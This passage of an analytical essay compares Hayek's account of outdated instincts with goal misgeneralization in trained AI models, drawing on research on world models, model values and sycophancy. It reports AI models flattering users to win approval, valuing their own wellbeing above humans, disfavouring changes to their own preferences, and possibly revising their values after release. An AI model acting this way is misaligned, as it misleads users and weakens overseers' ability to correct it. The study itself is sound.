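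Richens and Everitt generalise this method. They prove that, for almost all environments of the kind they consider, if an agent acts optimally under every such shift, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect its success. If the agent has a small amount of regret, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these shifts.

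Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so making good decisions requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. By the theorem, a medical AI that could adapt to the new ward as well as the doctor would need similar knowledge, however its developers had trained it.

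The theorem requires success under a very large set of shifts, and an agent that succeeds under fewer may have learned only part of the causal model. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that its reward depends on. This is true when an agent guesses whether a lamp is on, but not when it moves through a maze. Friedl and colleagues cite later work by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) that partly removes this restriction.

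Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that act over many steps. Their agents receive goals made up of a sequence of subgoals. Let n be the length of the longest sequences an agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If an action really leads to a certain outcome with probability p, the agent's behaviour is enough to estimate p with an error of at most

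√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.024 when n is 1,001. So an agent that can carry out long plans must have accurate information about what its actions do, even if nobody designed it to have a model of the world. An agent that pursues only the immediate results of its actions needs no such model. Richens and colleagues also show that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

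### Why knowledge doesn't secure the goal

None of this shows that a capable agent will pursue the goal its designers intended. As Friedl and colleagues point out, Richens and Everitt measure regret against a goal they take as given. They also prove that a causal model can serve any goal defined over the same environment, so a mouse with a perfect map of the maze can use it to reach either the cheese or the corner.

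The theorem is easy to misread because its premise is much stronger than its conclusion. An agent that had low regret under every shift, measured by the intended goal, couldn't have misgeneralized its goal under any of them. But the theorem concludes only that such an agent has a causal model, and an agent with a different goal can have one too. The badly behaved system in the ambiguity lemma, for example, has a perfect model of its world. If researchers found an accurate model of the environment inside an AI system, they would have evidence of its capabilities but not of its goals.

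Better knowledge can even make a wrong goal more harmful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that making a system's capabilities more robust without correcting its goal could lead to worse outcomes. A mouse looking for the corner with a poor map may find the cheese by accident, while one with a perfect map will take the shortest route to the corner and get the cheese only if it lies on that route.

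## What carries over from Hayek's case to the values of AI models

A mouse can know its maze perfectly and still head for the wrong corner, just as a voter can understand what prices do and still want the old price of grain back. If Hayek was right, both have a disposition that formed in an environment where it served some further end, and both now act in an environment where it doesn't. But the cases differ in how the disposition formed, who can say that it has failed, and what anyone can do about it.

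| | Hayek's small-band instincts | A trained AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What does the shaping | Selection, with no designer | Training that developers set up with a goal in mind |
| What it shapes | Inherited tendencies, which vary from person to person | The numbers inside one model, which every copy shares |
| What changed | Most people came to depend on strangers | The model meets situations that were rare or absent in training |
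| What counts as failure | Groups grow more slowly or become poorer | The model pursues something its developers did not intend |
| What corrects it | Learned rules that restrain the instincts | Tests, retraining and limits on use |

### Skill that outlasts its usefulness

In a small band, helping the people in view also kept the group alive, because everyone might need the injured hunter next year. In the training levels of the game CoinRun, reaching the end of the level also meant reaching the coin. Neither selection nor training could separate the two aims as long as both led to the same behaviour.

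The strongest likeness between the cases is that the skill remains when the link breaks. The CoinRun agent still dodged every enemy on its way past the coin. In the grain example, officials who freeze the price might ration the harvest very well. They could count every sack, print cards that nobody can forge and give every family an equal share, but the merchant's spare grain would stay three valleys away. Hayek made a similar point about charity. He thought someone who answered every appeal in the media would neglect the work they do best, and might become a tool of particular interest groups.

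Unlike the CoinRun agent, which can't consider whether the coin matters, a person may know what harm a price freeze does and still think equal shares are worth it. Hayek could argue that she underestimates the harm, but not that she has confused her goal with the intended one, because nobody intended anything when the instinct evolved.

### Intentions, standards and copies

The researchers could call the CoinRun agent's behaviour a failure because they had meant the agent to collect the coin. In the evolutionary case, the nearest thing to an intention is the effect a disposition was selected for. Sharing food, for example, spread because it helped people survive and have children, but people today have no duty to keep producing that effect.

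Hayek therefore needed another standard, and he used the success of groups. In a passage Caldwell quotes, he described selection as "the comparative increase of population and wealth" of groups that happened to follow certain practices. Someone who cares more about equality or leisure than about growth could accept his whole history of morals and still reject his judgment of the instincts.

A developer's intention is a clearer standard, but not necessarily a better one. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep people talking for as long as possible, and the assistant starts telling them to go to bed. By the company's standard, the assistant's goal has misgeneralized, but users might be glad of the change.

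People also created the order that their instincts fit badly. Nobody designed it as a whole, but it consists of what people do, so their instincts probably affected which kinds of market could arise. People can also change the order when it suits them badly, as Cohen hoped to do. An AI model usually has much less influence over the setting it works in. Its developers and their customers choose that setting, and can deal with a mismatch by changing the setting instead of the model. For example, they could let a model draft loan decisions but not issue them.

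Developers can test a model thousands of times before they release it, then change it and test again, which nobody could do with a hunting band. But any flaw the tests miss goes into every copy. If 20 of a region's 1,000 lenders unfairly turn down carpenters, a carpenter who approaches three different lenders at random has about one chance in 146,000 of meeting only unfair ones. If all 1,000 switch to the same model and it has the same prejudice, the carpenter can't borrow anywhere. Differences between people limit the harm a bad disposition can do, much as seeds that stay dormant limit a plant's losses in a drought.

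### Whether human evolution is evidence about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think companies should stop trying to build superhuman AI, base much of their case on human evolution. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with a squirrel, which could in principle store nuts because it understood winter and wanted descendants. But a simple urge to hide nuts was much easier to evolve. Humans likewise evolved a taste for sweetness instead of a concern for nutrition, and sweetness stopped being a reliable sign of nutrition once people could make sweets. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems similar urges, with results that nobody can predict.

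Jacob Cannell replies in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that evolution did rather well with humans. He estimates that they are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, measured by the number of copies of their genes. A commenter objects that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not their total number, and that such a gene can spread even while driving its species towards extinction. By that measure, people who could easily raise more children but choose not to are a failure.

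The conclusion depends on how success is measured, and Hayek's measure, population, favours Cannell. By that measure, people with small-band instincts have done very well in the extended order. Hayek would credit the learned rules that restrain those instincts. We can't tell from population figures alone whether he is right or whether the instincts were never much of a hindrance.

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight separates two questions that this dispute conflates. The first is whether people still pursue the aims evolution gave them, such as food, safety, status and parenthood. Dynomight scores modern people on seven such aims and gets an average of 8.2 out of 10, but admits the numbers are made up. The second is whether pursuing those aims still maximizes fitness. It plainly doesn't, since the most effective way to spread one's genes today is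 to donate eggs or sperm as widely as possible, and hardly anyone wants to. So the aims survived the change of environment better than their connection with fitness did, just as the tendency to run right survived when the coin moved. Dynomight adds that culture keeps birth rates higher than they would otherwise be, but sees no obvious counterpart that would keep an AI system aligned.

The most serious objection to the comparison is in Pope (2023), *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted leap in AI capabilities that safety methods fail to keep up with.) Today's Londoners have been learning from London since birth; they weren't trained in a hunting band and then moved there. Pope therefore regards ancient and modern people as two separate training runs of the same kind of system, so the difference in their behaviour isn't like the difference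 between a model in training and the same model in use.

Pope's objection also applies to Hayek. The people in Accra and Missouri who made generous offers to strangers had grown up with markets and had evidently learned from them. Hayek partly accepted this, writing that practices learned in infancy become as much a part of a person as anything inborn. A released model's weights usually stay fixed, so a closer human counterpart would be an adult forager who moves to a city and can't learn anything there.

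Pope goes further and says that people have no reason to cite human evolution at all once they understand why it turned out as it did and see that the same causes are absent from AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz answers in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. His objection seems fair, but the evidence from evolution is still modest. It shows that a proxy can diverge from whatever made it useful, but not how often this will happen in AI. The coin and cheese experiments show the same thing in systems that people trained, so the argument about AI no longer depends on examples from evolution.

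### The case for trusting a model's default values

A model's default values are the preferences it shows when nobody has told it which ones to adopt. Someone impressed by Hayek's defence of inherited rules might trust them for similar reasons:

1. Human writing carries norms that people have tested by living under them.
2. A model absorbs these norms in pretraining, the first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text.
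3. Developers and users then choose among models, and those with bad values lose out.

If all three premises held, default values might deserve the same benefit of the doubt that Hayek gave to established rules.

The first premise is partly right. Court judgments, contracts, advice columns and novels contain much of what people have learned about keeping promises and paying debts. But a norm can become common in writing because people enjoy writing about it, whether or not it helped any group prosper. Revenge, for example, is a popular subject for novels but would be a bad way to run a town. Hayek wrote that some of the most intelligent people of his time led the socialist movement, so he could hardly have expected writers to favour the rules he trusted.

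Other norms may be missing from the text because nobody needed to write them down. Hayek observed that learned morals often work as vague distastes for certain actions, and that people often don't know why they behave as they do. A model that learns from what people write may pick up their explanations more easily than their habits.

People also tested these norms under conditions that a model doesn't share. Among people, it often makes sense to give a stranger the benefit of the doubt, partly because a swindler has to find his victims one at a time and people warn each other about him. But if he finds a sentence that makes a model trust him, he can use it on every copy of that model the same day.

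### What the default values are

The second premise assumes that models have values of their own to begin with. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by giving 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 and asking which state of the world they preferred. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, pooled the answers, and looked for a set of scores that would predict them. Each outcome gets a mean score μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

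P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Such scores predicted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, these models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

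Larger models also had more similar scores, even when they came from different model families. Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the models learned from overlapping text, which would support the second premise. But companies also give their models similar training after the text stage, which could have the same effect.

Some of the values are hard to explain as tested human norms. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. No society is known to have prospered by following either rule. More reassuringly, larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force.

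The ratio of ten to one is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers assumed that the value of saving N lives in a country follows the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where a measures how much the number of lives matters and b is higher for favoured countries. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between their lives is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. Suppose the difference is 1.15. With a = 1 the exchange rate is about 3, but with a = 0.5 it is about 10. A model that pays little attention to numbers can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate from a fairly mild preference. That would still be a fault, but a different one.

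The scores may also depend on how researchers ask. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested survey-style measures of whether models share the values of particular cultures. The results changed considerably with the format of the questions, and a model's agreement with a culture on some issues didn't predict its agreement on others. This is compatible with the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found. Pooled answers can be consistent even when single answers vary with the wording, but a user normally gets only one answer to one wording.

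Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences affect a model's work. They first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models and again found consistent rankings, which predicted 94 per cent of choices they had held back. Then they asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of other language models compared the two pieces without knowing which was which.

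| What differed between the two prompts | Which piece the table counts | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high or low | High-ranked outcome | 51% |
| An appeal to work hard, or none | Appeal | 77% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61% |
| A harmful outcome, or no sponsor | Harmful outcome | 41% |

Over 8,400 comparisons, the first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent preferences in forced choices aren't evidence of goals that drive behaviour elsewhere.

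That is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4o is scheming on behalf of Japan. The rankings could still do harm, because a preference may matter more when a model gives advice than when it writes an essay. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' advice about donations did follow their preferences.

Assistants also have to judge what their users value, and they may do this inconsistently too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments of a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels. No single set of values could account for the answers, even approximately. By contrast, the assistant that booked Alice's flights had three fixed weights that someone could have read.

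### What user approval rewards

The third premise relies on selection, which improves values only if people choose models for having good ones. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that user ratings can't distinguish an assistant that helps people from one that makes people say it has helped. They think this is why chatbots flatter. The engineer's case has the same ambiguity, since a system could earn full marks either by judging the program or by predicting the engineer.

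OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

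The episode is a reason not to trust values just because users select them. It counts somewhat in favour of the process that revises those values, since people complained and the company responded. But flattery is easy to notice. If an assistant gave pleasant advice that slowly made people worse at managing money, users would rate the advice years before the harm appeared.

Developers can select more carefully than users do. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares developers to dog breeders, who choose both the conditions their animals live in and the traits they want. (Gradient descent is the method that adjusts a model's numbers during training.) Over thousands of years, dogs became calmer than wolves and strongly attached to people, and many breeds hardly ever attack without provocation. The essay argues that training should do even better, because it adjusts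 a model directly instead of relying on lucky mutations, and because a model can represent an idea like human welfare.

This is the best version of the third premise, but it makes a model's trustworthiness depend on the breeder. The essay concedes that wanting to sell a likeable assistant can conflict with making a good one. It also imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with more loving owners, which would be goal misgeneralization.

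Selection also needs variety. If large models converge on similar values, as Mazeika and colleagues found, a customer who switches companies may get much the same values. Competition would then show which model is faster or cheaper without testing the values they share.

Together, the premises give some reason to expect ordinary decency from a model in ordinary situations. They don't justify putting the burden of proof on the model's critics, as Hayek put it on critics of established rules. A developer who releases a model to millions of people can test it first and should have to show what the tests found.

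### Which layer resembles instinct

Hayek put instinct first in time, learned rules second and reason last. He thought instinct, the oldest layer, caused most of the trouble in the extended order. Models are also shaped in layers, first by pretraining on text and then by further training on examples and rewards that developers choose.

What a model learns from text corresponds to instinct in that it comes first, but the way the model learns it is closer to how people learn Hayek's rules. Hayek thought that people acquire a mind by "absorbing the results of a tradition", largely through imitation, and learning to predict what people write is a form of imitation. The content is a mixture of instincts and rules, because people write down both. For example, the text includes the law of contract and the complaint that a merchant who asks 20 coins for a sack of grain is a thief.

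The later training is most like Hayek's third source, deliberate design. Hayek distrusted large-scale design, and wrote that he always had to smile when books on evolution ended by calling on human reason to take control of future development. But he accepted using reason to examine and replace rules one at a time. Training a model out of a particular bad habit looks more like replacing a single rule than like planning an economy.

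If this matching is right, the older layer in models may cope better with new situations than the later one, which reverses Hayek's ordering. Human writing covers a very wide range of circumstances, while later training may cover only a few kinds of task. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training on ethical advice carried over to new situations better than training on cases like the test. Emergent misalignment also fits, since a little late training on insecure code made a model behave badly far outside programming.

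The reversal is only partial. Human writing also contains bad examples, and Kutasov and colleagues suspected that models fall back on these in unfamiliar situations. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, only harmful outcomes affected the quality of the work. The researchers chose these outcomes because later training had probably taught models to avoid them, so the comparison isn't quite fair to what models learned earlier from human writing. Still, the result suggests that late training can affect behavior beyond its own examples.

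The age of a layer of dispositions may matter less than the range of conditions that shaped it. The instincts Hayek described were both old and shaped by a narrow range of conditions, so he didn't have to say which of these was the problem. In a model, however, the older layer is the one shaped by the broader range of conditions.

### Whether a value's origin undermines it

Knowing where a value came from doesn't settle whether to keep it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain why with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. A man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that somebody gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. His belief could still be true, and one species of baobab does come from Australia. But he is no longer justified in holding it until he finds other evidence.

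Evolutionary debunking arguments treat values in the same way. According to these arguments, selection favoured certain values because they helped people reproduce, whether or not they were correct, so holding them is no evidence that they are correct. Local arguments target particular values, such as a preference for one's own species, while global arguments target all of morality. Dale and Saad think global arguments are arguably the least plausible, because it can be more reasonable to reject one argument than to give up most of what one believes.

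Hayek's charge of atavism is in effect a local debunking argument against the demand for equal shares. But the same kind of argument applies to property and contract, because on his account these rules spread by making groups larger and richer, which doesn't show that they are just. Hayek partly accepted this, concluding that "no universally valid system of ethics can ever be known to us".

A model's default values are equally open to doubt. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, and training on ratings rewards it for pleasing people. Neither process checks whether a value is right. This removes the automatic trust that the three premises were meant to supply, but it gives no reason to think the values are wrong. When a model outputs the claim that cruelty is bad, the claim is true, and people have better grounds for believing it than the model's training.

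Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by holding that moral truths depend on human attitudes, such as what people would accept after fully informed reflection. Dale and Saad argue that this helps less than it seems to. People who believe that wasting food is always wrong, for instance, might give up that belief if they were fully informed about how it evolved.

Dale and Saad worry most about an AI system that applies such arguments to itself. It would know that humans chose its values, that selection shaped those humans, and that people often influence one another by means other than good reasons. If it first met these arguments after its release, meeting them would itself be a change of environment, and a system that behaved well throughout training might revise its values. Hiding the arguments probably wouldn't work, because a capable system could work them out, or notice that they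 were missing and infer that somebody feared what it would conclude.

Training a model to accept only good debunking arguments also has risks. If it learns to give up favouritism towards one species because that attitude grew out of tribal loyalty, it might also give up the importance it places on friends and family, which has similar roots. This would be goal misgeneralization, even though the model was trying to reason well.

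Dale and Saad therefore prefer systems that change their values too little to systems that change them too much, as long as people can still correct them. This resembles Hayek's burden of proof, but Hayek favoured established rules because they had survived. Dale and Saad favour existing values because a powerful system that drops a good value could do irreversible damage, while people can fix a system that keeps a bad one. The condition about correction may be hard to meet. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less favourable to future changes in their own preferences, though they saw no sign that the models actively resisted such changes.

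To make rash changes less likely, Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AI systems that can act only when most or all of its members agree. In the small version they sketch, researchers would further train three copies of GPT-4, one to respond as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral duties and one as a defender of common sense. The researchers would give all three fabricated evidence that the badness of early death is an evolutionary illusion, then ask them to vote on killing a person (in fact imaginary) for a slightly larger budget. Under a unanimity rule, one vote against would block the proposal.

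The plan works only if different arguments mislead different members. Three copies of one model share the dispositions their original training produced, and further training in different outlooks may not change those. Models from three companies would be better, but the convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found suggests that the same argument might mislead even them.
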